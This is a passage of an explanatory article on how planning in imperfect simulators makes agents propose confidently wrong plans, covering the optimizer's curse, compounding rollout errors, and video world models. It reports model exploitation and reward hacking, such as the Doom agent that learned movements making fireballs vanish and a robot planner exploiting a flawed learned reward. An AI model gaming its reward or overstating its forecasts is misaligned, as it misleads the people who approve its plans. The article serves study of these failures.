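# Sim-to-real gaps as a source of confident but wrong agent proposals

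## How planning in a simulator can yield confident but wrong proposals

A sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a plan performs in a simulator and how it performs in reality. A simulator, in the broad sense, is any model that predicts the effects of an action, such as a physics engine for a robot arm, a set of equations for a power grid, or a neural network fitted to hospital records of how patients responded to drugs. People plan in simulators because real-world trial and error is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

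The sim-to-real gap is especially troublesome because it affects some plans more than others, and an agent (a program that chooses actions) picks the plan that scores best in the simulator. A plan can score best because it is good or because the simulator errs in its favour, and searching through more plans gives such errors more chances to decide the result. The winning plan often goes to a person, such as a doctor or a grid operator, as a recommendation with a predicted outcome. That prediction comes from the same simulator, so it includes any error that raised the plan's score.

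### The planning loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic terms. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of a robot arm and the objects on the table in front of it. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and the dynamics determine which state follows. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

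Following a policy or a fixed list of actions inside a simulator produces a rollout, a sequence of simulated steps. The return is the total reward over the rollout, usually with later rewards discounted. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write the expected return as the average of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ (with t = T)

where r₀ is the first reward, T is the number of steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead the predictions count. Discounting limits it gradually: a γ of 0.9 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 10 steps, and a γ of 0.99 to about 100.

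With these pieces the loop runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. A planner generates candidate plans.
3. The simulator rolls out each candidate and adds up the predicted return.
4. The planner keeps the best candidates, varies them and scores the variations, until its time runs out.
5. The agent executes the top plan, or only its first action before planning again, or shows the plan to a person for approval.

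A planner can consider many candidates for each decision. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) compared planners on navigation and robot-arm tasks, and the strongest existing method ran 9,000 rollouts per decision.

Simulators come in two broad types, which tend to go wrong in different places. Engineers build some by hand from known laws. These err where the builders simplified something or set a parameter wrongly (friction, for instance), but an expert can at least read the equations. Others, called world models, are learned from data, usually by a neural network. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues describes running an initial policy, recording what happens, fitting a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then planning with that network. This works tolerably when the recorded data cover the states and actions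 that matter. Elsewhere the network still returns a prediction, and nothing in the prediction marks it as a guess. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisation will naturally pick out the model's inaccuracies where they raise predicted performance.

### A shortcut that looks better than it is

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a frozen pond or walk around it. Crossing earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Walking around always earns 6. The crossing has a 90% chance of success in the simulator, but its true chance is 50%.

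| Plan | Predicted return | True expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Safe route | 6 | 6 |

The agent proposes the shortcut, which it predicts will yield 9. The shortcut actually yields 5 on average, so the person who approves it gets an average of 4 less than the forecast and 1 less than the route the agent rejected would have yielded.

The simulator is right about the safe route, but even a modest error about the shortcut can make the agent choose the wrong plan. The two plans break even when the shortcut's success rate is 60%, so an estimate of 59% would have been wrong but harmless. An estimate of 10% would have been as far off as the simulator's 90%, but the agent would still have correctly taken the safe route, and nobody would have discovered the error. Agents are therefore more likely to act on a simulator's overestimates of a plan than on its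 underestimates, which mostly go unnoticed.

One trial cannot show whether the forecast of a 90% success rate is right. The robot actually gets across half the time, but a single success would make the forecast look correct.

### The optimizer's curse

In the shortcut example, the simulator was already wrong about a particular plan before the planner chose one. Disappointment can arise even when the estimates are right on average for every plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The argument also applies to a planner that ranks simulated returns.

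The proof takes two lines, in the version that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives. Call the plan with the highest estimate the winner, and the plan with the highest true value the best. Then

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ winner's estimate − best plan's true value ≥ best plan's estimate − best plan's true value.

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than the best one, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than the winner. If the estimates are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

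When an agent picks the plan with the highest estimated value, the average overestimate grows with the number of plans it compares. If all the plans are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise among 3 plans, 1.54 among 10 and 2.51 among 100. These figures are the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, the chance that all n do is F(v)ⁿ, and the average of the maximum follows from that. For example, if 100 plans are each worth 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the agent will typically report that its chosen plan is worth about 11.

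The effect is strongest when the plans are equally good. When one plan is clearly better, it usually wins on merit and depends less on a lucky estimate. When Smith and Winkler spaced three plans one standard deviation apart, the average excess fell to 0.54 and the best plan won 73% of the time. (They first reported 0.22, then found an error in their simulation and published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).) Errors that the plans share also reduce the effect. If two plans for an oil field both rest on the same overestimate of the oil in place, it raises both scores and gives neither an advantage, though it still makes the forecast wrong.

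Picking the option with the higher estimate can be reasonable despite the optimizer's curse. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes this point about decision trees in *The optimizer's curse*, adding that the trouble starts when someone reads the winner's estimate as a forecast. It makes no difference which of 100 equal plans the agent picks, but the inflated estimate matters a good deal if a manager compares the announced 11 with the 8 measured under current practice and switches.

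Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and mix it with what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of plans of some kind scatter around an average m with variance τ², and the estimates add noise with variance σ². If both follow bell curves, the best guess at a plan's true value is

m + w × (estimate − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

A noisy estimate has a small w and moves most of the way back to m. Suppose shortcuts like the one over the pond are worth 5 on average, so m is 5, and the noise variance is four times the variance among real shortcuts. Then w is one fifth, and the estimate of 9 shrinks to 5.8. The safe route is familiar enough to need no correction, so its estimate stays at 6 and the agent chooses it. If all plans share the same m and w, shrinking corrects their estimated values but leaves their order unchanged. In either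 case, if the assumed distributions are right, the plan with the highest shrunken estimate is worth what the agent expects on average.

That proviso is the weak point. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Running more rollouts measures the simulator's noise but misses any systematic error. If the simulator has the ice too thick, every rollout contains the same mistake. Ten thousand rollouts reduce the visible noise almost to zero, w rises towards one, and the "corrected" value settles at 9. The formula fails here because it removes only scatter, and the error is in the average. A record of how far earlier simulated plans fell short in reality would be a better basis, but it helps only with plans that resemble the ones in the record.

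### Errors that build up along a rollout

Selection among noisy scores would cause trouble even for single-step plans. Longer plans add another source of error, because a rollout feeds each predicted state back into the simulator as the input for the next prediction. Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, write a prediction h steps ahead as the one-step model applied h times, so each application starts from a state that carries the earlier errors. Asadi and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, point out that the predicted state may be physically impossible, such as a cup halfway through a table. A one-step model has not been trained on such states, so its next prediction could be almost anything. Asadi and colleagues propose a model that predicts the result of a whole action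 sequence at once, without using its own output as input.

How fast the error grows depends on the system. Let ε be the largest possible error in a single prediction, and L the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can multiply the difference between two states. The error after each step is then at most L times the previous error plus ε, and after H steps it can reach ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate in a slightly rougher form. In a system where small disturbances grow, such as a ball balanced on a fingertip, L is above 1. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the error can grow to as much as 1.87 in twenty steps. In a system that tends to settle back after a disturbance, such as a ball in a bowl, L is below 1. With the same ε and L = 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.05.

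Short horizons and frequent replanning limit this problem. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner controls a simulated two-link pendulum by planning a few steps ahead and replanning at every step, and its predicted returns stayed close to the actual ones. The paper credits the short horizon and perhaps the replanning. It tested this on only one task, with three training runs, and acknowledges that models of other environments may be less accurate. The result also depends on the agent observing what happens after each action before it plans again, which it can't do if a person approves a ten-step plan and lets it run to the end.

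Planning over a short horizon can also produce bad proposals. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had a planner control a simulated one-legged hopper, looking 20 steps ahead with exact physics and the exact reward. Even so, searching harder lowered the return from 575 to 396, because in most runs the hopper fell before the episode ended and a 20-step forecast was too short to predict the fall.

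*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted return of each executed plan with the return that followed. Every planner's predictions were too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. The gap was nearly the same for planners that searched in quite different ways, which suggests that aggressive search was not the main cause. The paper attributes the gap to the estimate of what happens after the plan ends, which the training method deliberately makes optimistic.

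### Search that leaves the data

The third source of error is the search itself, which can produce an out-of-model plan, meaning a plan that reaches situations where the simulator has no sound basis for its predictions. The clearest experiment is again by Bakshi and Bose, though its physics are exact and the faulty component is a learned reward.

A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. The planner started from a policy copied from demonstrations, and that policy alone opened the drawer in all ten runs. The planner then searched around the policy for plans rated highly by a small neural network, which was trained on judgements of which of two clips showed better behaviour. When this scorer was trained on 500 synthetic judgements, hard search left the drawer shut in 9 of 20 runs. In one recorded episode, the arm lifted its hand into a part of the workspace absent from the training data,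 and the scorer rated this highly. When the scorer was trained on 300 human judgements, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. With the true reward, the same search opened the drawer every time and did better than the demonstrations, so the failures came from the scorer's inaccuracy rather than the search.

The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem, because it uses data held back from training, which come from the same places as the training data, and the planner's candidates come from elsewhere. The scorer trained on human judgements agreed with 97% of the held-back judgements, the best result of any scorer in the study. The synthetic one agreed with 88%, yet its ratings of the plans the planner was comparing had almost no correlation (0.07) with the true returns.

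Bakshi and Bose also interpret their results as showing two different failures. With the synthetic judgements, the scorer's rating of the executed episode rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the arm had found states the scorer overrates. With the human judgements, the rating fell too. The plans scored well when the planner chose them, but those high scores did not persist on replanning, which is closer to the optimizer's curse. They call this an interpretation, not a proven mechanism. Search can still help outside the data, as it did on a window-opening task where most states lay outside it.

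Errors concentrated in one plan can inflate the top score far more than independent noise does. Suppose the errors across N candidate plans have a standard deviation of σ. In the worst case, all the error falls on the plan that ranks first, and its score is too high by σ√(N − 1) relative to the average candidate. For 100 plans, this is almost 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for independent noise. Real errors may be less concentrated, but searching for the highest score favors the plans whose scores are most inflated.

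More search cannot fix a fault of this kind. Sommer and Schilling examined the failures of a planner that moved a cube with a robot arm, and found that the world model predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. They ran the planner, recorded its failures, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner, which raised the success rate from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. Bakshi and Bose found a similar effect on the drawer. When they used half of the 500 judgements on the planner's own behaviour, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

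### Why the proposal looks certain

If someone asks how sure the agent is about the shortcut, it can run 10,000 rollouts of the crossing in the simulator, count 9,000 successes, and report a return of 9 with a standard error of 0.03. The calculation is correct, but the true value is 5, more than 130 standard errors away.

The error bar covers only how much the result would vary by chance if the simulator's model of the ice were correct. It leaves out model uncertainty, which comes from too little data or a wrong model. Estimating that requires another method, such as training several models on the same data and treating disagreement between them as a warning. But in Bakshi and Bose's experiments, such disagreement understated the real spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same data share mistakes.

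An explanation has the same limitation. The agent may justify the crossing by pointing out that the ice held in nine of ten simulated trips, which accurately explains why it chose the plan. A careful reader can check that the explanation fits the forecast and that the forecast fits the rollouts, but these will all agree because they come from the same model. Asking for more detail doesn't help, because the detail comes from that model too. Evidence against the plan has to come from outside the model, for example from someone drilling a hole in the real ice.

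Selection makes the impression stronger because the person sees the winner and its score, but usually not the thousands of candidates behind it. The same score deserves a different amount of trust if it is the best of 9,000 than if it is the best of 3.

### Model exploitation and reward hacking

Choosing a plan because simulator errors make it look better than it is is usually called model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models with human preferences, describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to reach high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. This requires no intent, since a planner that simply sorts plans by score will do it. In reward hacking, by contrast, the predicted consequences may be entirely correct, but the plan scores well on a stated goal that fails to capture the intended one. The robot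 exploits the model if it crosses the pond because the simulator has the ice too thick, and hacks the reward if it crosses safely but soaks the parcel because the reward counted only arrival. Better measurements of the ice would fix only the first problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) makes the distinction exact by comparing how two models, or two reward functions, rank the same policies. The drawer experiment had exact physics and a faulty learned reward, so it strictly belongs with reward hacking, although the search went wrong in the same way.

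## Agents trained in learned video simulators, from Doom to robot arms

An early and well-documented case of model exploitation comes from the video game Doom. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's predictions of the game, then had it play the real game. With one setting of the simulator, the agent survived for almost a minute in the predictions but less than six seconds in the real game. Robotics researchers now train policies in a similar way inside AI video generators, and some of those policies learn to succeed only in the video.

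These systems do most of their search during training, by comparing the simulated returns of whole policies or of small changes to one policy. Like the planners in the previous section, which compared plans before each decision, they favour options whose returns the simulator overestimates.

### The Doom experiment

The Take Cover task puts the player in a room where monsters on the far side throw fireballs. The return is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about 60 seconds. An agent solves the task if it survives for more than 750 time steps on average over 100 games. Ha and Schmidhuber built their agent in five stages.

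1. They recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random.
2. They used the recordings to train an image encoder, a network that compresses each frame into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. It also predicted whether the player would die.
4. They searched for a controller that survived as long as possible inside these predictions. The controller was a tiny policy with 1,088 adjustable parameters, and the search was evolutionary: it tried many settings, kept the ones that scored well and varied them.
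5. They put the finished controller into the game.

The game itself does not run at all during the search. The controller sees only predicted numbers.

In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing a single shot in some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the actual game. The world model was only approximate and couldn't keep the number of monsters right. Its predictions were wrong in the situations the tricks created, which were unlike those in the recorded games.

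Ha and Schmidhuber point to a second cause. The controller's input included the recurrent network's memory, which they compare to letting a player see the game engine's internal state and not just the screen. The controller could look for movements that pushed the memory into a state without fireballs, which is easier than learning to dodge them.

### Adding randomness to the simulator

The recurrent network predicts the next state as a mixture of bell curves, and different curves can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. The simulator draws the next state at random from this mixture, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the simulator nearly always picks the most likely next state, and at a high temperature it often picks less likely ones.

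Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 games. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
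| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The controller trained in the simulator at a temperature of 0.10 did slightly worse in the real game than random play. The monsters in that simulator never fired, whatever the agent did, probably because not firing is the most likely event at almost every moment. Almost any behaviour therefore earned a near-perfect score, and nothing rewarded dodging. This failure is cruder than the vanishing fireballs, because the search did not have to find a trick to score well.

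Someone who chose among the five controllers by simulated score would have picked the one that did worst in the game. The scores come from five different simulators, so they are not strictly comparable, but a person who saw only those scores could not have known that the controller scoring 918 would do better in the game than the one scoring 2086.

More randomness in the simulator made cheating harder. A trick like extinguishing a fireball helps the controller if the simulator responds to the same movement in the same way every time. With more randomness, the movement works only sometimes, so the trick helps less. Dodging loses less of its value because it works against many different fireballs. The simulator at a temperature of 1.15 was also harder than the actual game, which is why the controller did better in the game than forecast.

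Too much randomness in the simulator hurt learning. Fireballs moved erratically, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. When luck decides more of the outcome, good and bad controllers score more alike, which makes it harder for the search to find the better ones. At a temperature of 1.30, survival in the actual game fell to 753 steps, though the results varied less from game to game, which Ha and Schmidhuber interpreted as a sign of a less risky strategy.

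*World Models* treats temperature as a setting to tune, which limits the remedy because only trials in the actual game show that 1.15 is the best value. Scores in the simulator simply fall as the temperature rises. Doom was simple enough for one pass of training, but for harder tasks the paper recommends a loop in which the current controller gathers new experience in the real environment and the world model trains on it before the controller trains again.

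### Imagined rewards in Dreamer agents

Dreamer, a later family of agents, runs such a loop by default. Its world model predicts both states and rewards, its policy trains on imagined rollouts, and it keeps adding real experience. The loop may still fail to correct the model if real rewards are very rare. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, tested this with DreamerV3 on a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a maze with almost no reward along the way. After 500,000 steps, the average reward was 1.50 in imagined rollouts and 0.03 in the agent's recorded experience. The return in test runs stayed below 0.05. When the robot received frequent rewards for progress, the gap between imagined and recorded reward stayed below 0.05.

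This is a small preprint by one independent researcher, and some of its claims have weaker support than the headline ratio. Khassanov proposes an early-warning signal, a training statistic that falls as the world model's predictions converge with what it infers from new observations. The statistic has a correlation of −0.91 with the later reward gap. But each quantity moves steadily in one direction during training, which is enough to produce a strong correlation, and the ratio was already 50 after 100,000 steps. Khassanov also predicts that a combined remedy would shrink the gap 14-fold, but did not measure this reduction.

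The small gap that *Dream-MPC* found between predicted and actual returns on its pendulum task also came from a Dreamer agent, so these agents do not always overestimate their returns. The conditions were much easier, however. The task gave informative rewards throughout, and the agent planned 15 steps ahead in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a new camera image before each plan.

The agent also searched very little. It improved five candidate plans once each, which took 75 evaluations of the world model per decision, against 120,000 for two older planners in the same comparison. Like the short horizon, this limited search may have helped keep the forecasts accurate, since a planner with only five candidates has few chances to find a plan that the model wrongly rates highly. In separate tests, longer horizons and more rounds of improvement lowered performance on some tasks, and the paper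 suggests this was because the model was inaccurate.

### False successes on robot arms

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies usually learn by copying human demonstrations, so they perform poorly in situations the demonstrations leave out. Reinforcement learning could improve them, but it needs thousands of attempts, and on a real robot someone has to reset the scene after each one. The policy can instead practise inside a video generator, which takes the current image and a list of movements and produces a video of what would follow.

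Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *WoVR* where the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the same movements on the real robot miss the object. They call such a mismatch a hallucination. If training rewards the imagined grasp, the policy learns movements that succeed only in the video. As the policy changes, its movements also drift from those in the video model's training data, which makes further false successes more likely.

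Their method tries to limit the damage in several places.

1. The starting policy makes 1,500 attempts at the tasks, and a video model trains on the recordings.
2. The video model generates a few frames at a time. Its input always includes the very first frame of the episode, which keeps objects and background from drifting.
3. A small image classifier looks at the generated frames and gives a reward of 1 if the task appears complete.
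4. The policy practises in groups of imagined rollouts and shifts towards the ones that beat their group's average. Some rollouts begin at the start of the task. Others begin from a recorded moment just before the point where the starting policy tends to fail.
5. Partway through, the improved policy makes 1,000 new attempts. The video model trains on those as well, and practice resumes.

Starting a rollout near the critical moment shortens the prediction. A rollout from the beginning may have to generate a long approach before the gripper touches anything, and small errors can build up along the way until the simulator shows a grasp where the real gripper would miss.

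Jiang and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on two real arms with three tasks each. They compared it with WMPO, an earlier method that also trains inside a video model but lacks these precautions. On LIBERO, each training method could use 2,500 attempts in the target environment. The figures are success rates in percent. For the LIBERO column, training started from a policy that had been given one demonstration per task.

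| Training | LIBERO | Franka arm | Piper arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40.5 | 51.1 | 15.5 |
| Plus reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | 44.6 | – | – |
| Plus WMPO | 50.9 | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| Plus WoVR | 69.5 | 80.0 | 28.9 |

Imagined practice therefore helped, even with an imperfect video model. On the longest LIBERO tasks, WMPO did not improve on the starting success rate of 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%, which is consistent with errors building up along a rollout. In 90 trials each on the Franka robot arm, WoVR succeeded 72 times and WMPO 58. In 90 trials each on the Piper, a less precise arm, they succeeded 26 and 17 times, a difference that chance could explain.

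The clearest sign of exploitation is in the training curves. Before the video model's update, the policy's success rate in the generated videos could go on rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. After the update the two came closer together. (LIBERO is itself a physics simulator, so it stands in for reality here.)

The source of the new data mattered more than the amount. On two groups of tasks, 1,000 extra recordings from the original policy raised the average success rate from 75.8% to 77.5%, while the same number of recordings from the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. The full method reached 79.7% without the rollouts that start near critical moments. The starting policy's success rate was 50.0%, so although false successes limited the training, most of the gain remained when Jiang and colleagues left out either precaution.

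How much a policy can gain depends heavily on the accuracy of the video model it trains in. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained policies on the same group of LIBERO tasks in three video models of differing accuracy. The success rate rose by 0.8 percentage points with the least accurate model, 13.8 with the middle one and 33.4 with the most accurate.

Other groups try to keep the policy from learning from false successes. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate network that gives each eight-frame piece of generated video a hallucination score. The network learns from generated clips and the recordings they should have matched, which researchers compare on image features, depth and motion. A fourth component of the score measures only how sharp and clean the generated frames look, and a false grasp can look clean. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) relies less on imagined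 outcomes. Its video model helps choose among candidate actions, but the policy learns by copying real executions, so an imagined success alone never becomes a training example.

### Repairing the simulator with preferences

Recording new attempts, as WoVR does, can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* instead asks people to compare imagined rollouts, on the grounds that almost anyone can tell when an object passes through a wall, even someone who could not demonstrate the task.

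Suppose a maze agent can reach its goal in seven steps along the corridors or, because of an error in its world model, in three steps through a wall. A person asked which rollout is better may choose the faster one, and training on that answer rewards the exploit. RENEW instead asks which rollout is more realistic.

The answers train the world model itself. Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to rollout A, added up over its steps. The method treats the chance that a person finds A more realistic than B as

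1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))).

Training adjusts the world model so that this formula assigns high probability to the choices people made, which makes realistic transitions more likely and unrealistic ones less likely.

One comparison provides little information, so RENEW asks for comparisons where they should help most. It measures model uncertainty by the disagreement among three world models and picks starting states in proportion to that uncertainty. From these states, it takes random actions, generates several possible next states and asks which is the most plausible. It measures the uncertainty again after each round of training.

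In mazes of four sizes, the original world models predicted 84–88% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised this to 94–97%, while the same number of comparisons from randomly chosen states raised it to 90–93%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random states made the world model worse, apparently because training overwrote things it had already learned. RENEW reduced the model's error by about a third.

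In these tests, a program that knew the true next state gave the answers instead of people, so the answers were never uncertain or wrong. The tests covered small grid puzzles and simple control tasks, which are much simpler than video of a gripper closing on a tomato. Training a world model from comparisons alone took about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded transitions, so the method makes more sense for repairing an existing model than for building one from scratch.

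The results also measure how accurately the repaired models predict, not whether an agent that plans in them behaves better. In the largest maze, about one in twenty predicted transitions was still wrong. A randomly wandering agent might seldom benefit from such an error, but a search for the shortest route will tend to find any remaining hole in a wall.

### Planning can fail with a usable model

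A bad plan can come from the rule used to score plans rather than from the world model. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026), Vesessook and Yang studied planners that carry out only the first part of each plan before replanning. A common rule scores each plan by how close its final predicted state is to the goal. But the agent replans before the plan ends, so the score is based on a point in the plan that the agent never reaches.

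On two standard tasks, Vesessook and Yang fixed the planner by scoring the state at the end of the part of the plan it would carry out. On a wider set of tasks, adding up costs along the whole route largely fixed it.

A navigation task with a distant door was harder, because a route that looks promising can lead away from the only way through. With the best single-number score, the planner reached the goal in 26.5% of runs. When Vesessook and Yang gave it intermediate waypoints and a separate component to steer between them, it succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7% of runs. The learned representation could therefore support a working plan, although this was not apparent when the planner relied on a single-number score. A simple method that looks up the nearest stored example also did well, so the result does not show that elaborate planning was necessary.

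A world model can predict more accurately and still plan worse. *VPFlow* (2026) compared a model that learns to predict its own next internal state with one that learns to predict how valuable a state is for reaching the goal. The first had lower prediction error but planned worse. On a cube task with camera images, its error fell almost to zero because it had learned an internal representation that was trivial to predict, and the agent never reached the goal. Low error in predicting a model's own internal states is therefore weak evidence that its plans will work.

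### Video models as judges of robot policies

Video models also have a less demanding use, which is comparing finished policies. Developers often need to know which of several policies is best, and testing on robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. A video model's predicted success rates need not be exact if it ranks the policies correctly.

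In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran one of the larger tests of this idea. They adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to show the views from four robot cameras, given a starting image and the robot's planned poses. The policy being tested chose its movements from the generated images, and the simulator then generated new images based on those movements. They ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each generated video showed a success. The whole project included more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

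The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low. It also worked on scenes that an image editor had altered. For the best policy, it correctly predicted that performance would drop least with extra toys on the table, more with a new background, and most when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object.

The same system found unsafe behaviour before it occurred on a robot. Told to grab a red block quickly, the policy moved its gripper into a person's hand in the generated video. In another video, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt these scenes with props, and the robot did the same things. Missed dangers are more serious than false alarms in this use, since a false alarm only leads to one extra test. The confirmed alarms do not show how many dangers the video model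 missed.

Each test episode lasted only eight seconds, and the model handled contact with small objects poorly. In one video, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was touching a different one.

Several later models also rank policies well. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies, with success rates from 29% to 85%, in the same order as the LIBERO simulator, and its predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. This result shows agreement between two simulators, not with real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found near-perfect agreement with real robots, except that it predicted a tie between two policies that were one success apart.

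Errors in video models often make weak and strong policies look more alike. *PrimeSim* tested another video model that underrated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model overrated weak policies by showing failed grasps as completed tasks. The best-fit line through its predictions gives a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails. DreamTrue's own model, which trains on what would have happened under different actions, cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

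Video models differ greatly in how often they show a task succeeding when it should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) altered scenes so that the task should fail, then checked whether the generated video showed a success anyway. One model showed a success in 60% of cases, a second in 38% and a third in none, with about 30 videos per model.

Visual realism is a poor guide to which video models to trust. Ma and colleagues compared seven models using 324,000 generated segments, which they chained into full episodes for people to grade against real recordings. The models that evaluated policies best were those whose videos kept following the robot's actions over long episodes, and short-term visual realism mattered less. Generation settings can also matter. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked two robot policies, Octo and OpenVLA, in the wrong order when they generated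 each piece of video in two refinement steps to save time.

Many projects use another AI model to judge whether a video shows a success, which adds a second source of error. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o assigned success or near-success scores to videos where the scene had hardly changed. Such an error would raise a policy's score even if the video were accurate.

Some ranking tests are also easier than they look. *OSCAR* (2026) found a significant correlation between generated and real results for seven policies, but its video model replayed movements the robots had already made. The policy cannot react to the model's mistakes in a replay, so it cannot exploit them.

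The policies in these comparisons learned mostly from human demonstrations or real trials and had no chance to adapt to the errors of the model used to evaluate them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the video. The Doom controller trained in the lowest-temperature simulator is an extreme example, since that simulator would have ranked it near the top. Good agreement on independent policies supports using a video model to compare them, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can evaluate a policy trained inside it for thousands of rollouts. WoVR's training curves come close to testing this second case, and they show agreement weakening until Jiang and colleagues updated the video model with the new policy's own attempts.

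## The proof that an imperfect simulator can rank plans wrongly

Several video models in the previous section ranked a handful of robot policies correctly even though their predicted success rates were off. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., May 2026) proves that a simulator whose ranking of all possible policies differs at all from the real one must reverse the order of some pair, unless it gives every policy the same value. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which large reversals cannot occur.

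### What counts as exploitable

Fix a task, meaning the states, actions, rewards, starting point and discount factor. Write J_sim(π) for the expected return of policy π in the simulator and J_real(π) for its expected return in reality. The simulator is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π) < J_real(π′).

The shortcut over the frozen pond fits this definition, and so does the Doom agent that learned to extinguish fireballs.

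The definition concerns only how a simulator ranks policies. A simulator that doubles every return is not exploitable, although all its forecasts are wrong. The definition also does not cover the inflated forecasts that the optimizer's curse produces when the ranking is right.

The theorem excludes two kinds of simulator. A trivial simulator gives every policy the same return, as the Doom simulator nearly did at its lowest temperature. It can't reverse the order of two policies, but it is useless for choosing between them. An equivalent simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does, including ties.

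### The theorem and why it holds

The main result is that if neither the simulator nor reality is trivial, and the two are not equivalent, then the simulator is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, so a policy is a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it, so that changing any of that policy's probabilities slightly, in either direction, gives another policy in the set.

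The theorem rules out a coarse simulator that fails to tell some policies apart but never reverses the order of any two. This is not a tautology. By definition, a simulator that is not equivalent to reality must rank some pair of policies differently than reality does, but the definition alone would allow every such difference to be a tie.

An imperfect simulator can still be equivalent when there is only one decision to make. For example, an estimate of 59% for the single pond is harmless, because crossing more often lowers the return both in the simulator and in reality. Equivalence is much harder to achieve with two decisions. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries a day, one past an eastern pond and one past a western pond, with the same rewards as before. The simulator's estimate for the eastern crossing is 59%, but the true figure is 50%. Its estimate for the western crossing, 55%,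 is correct.

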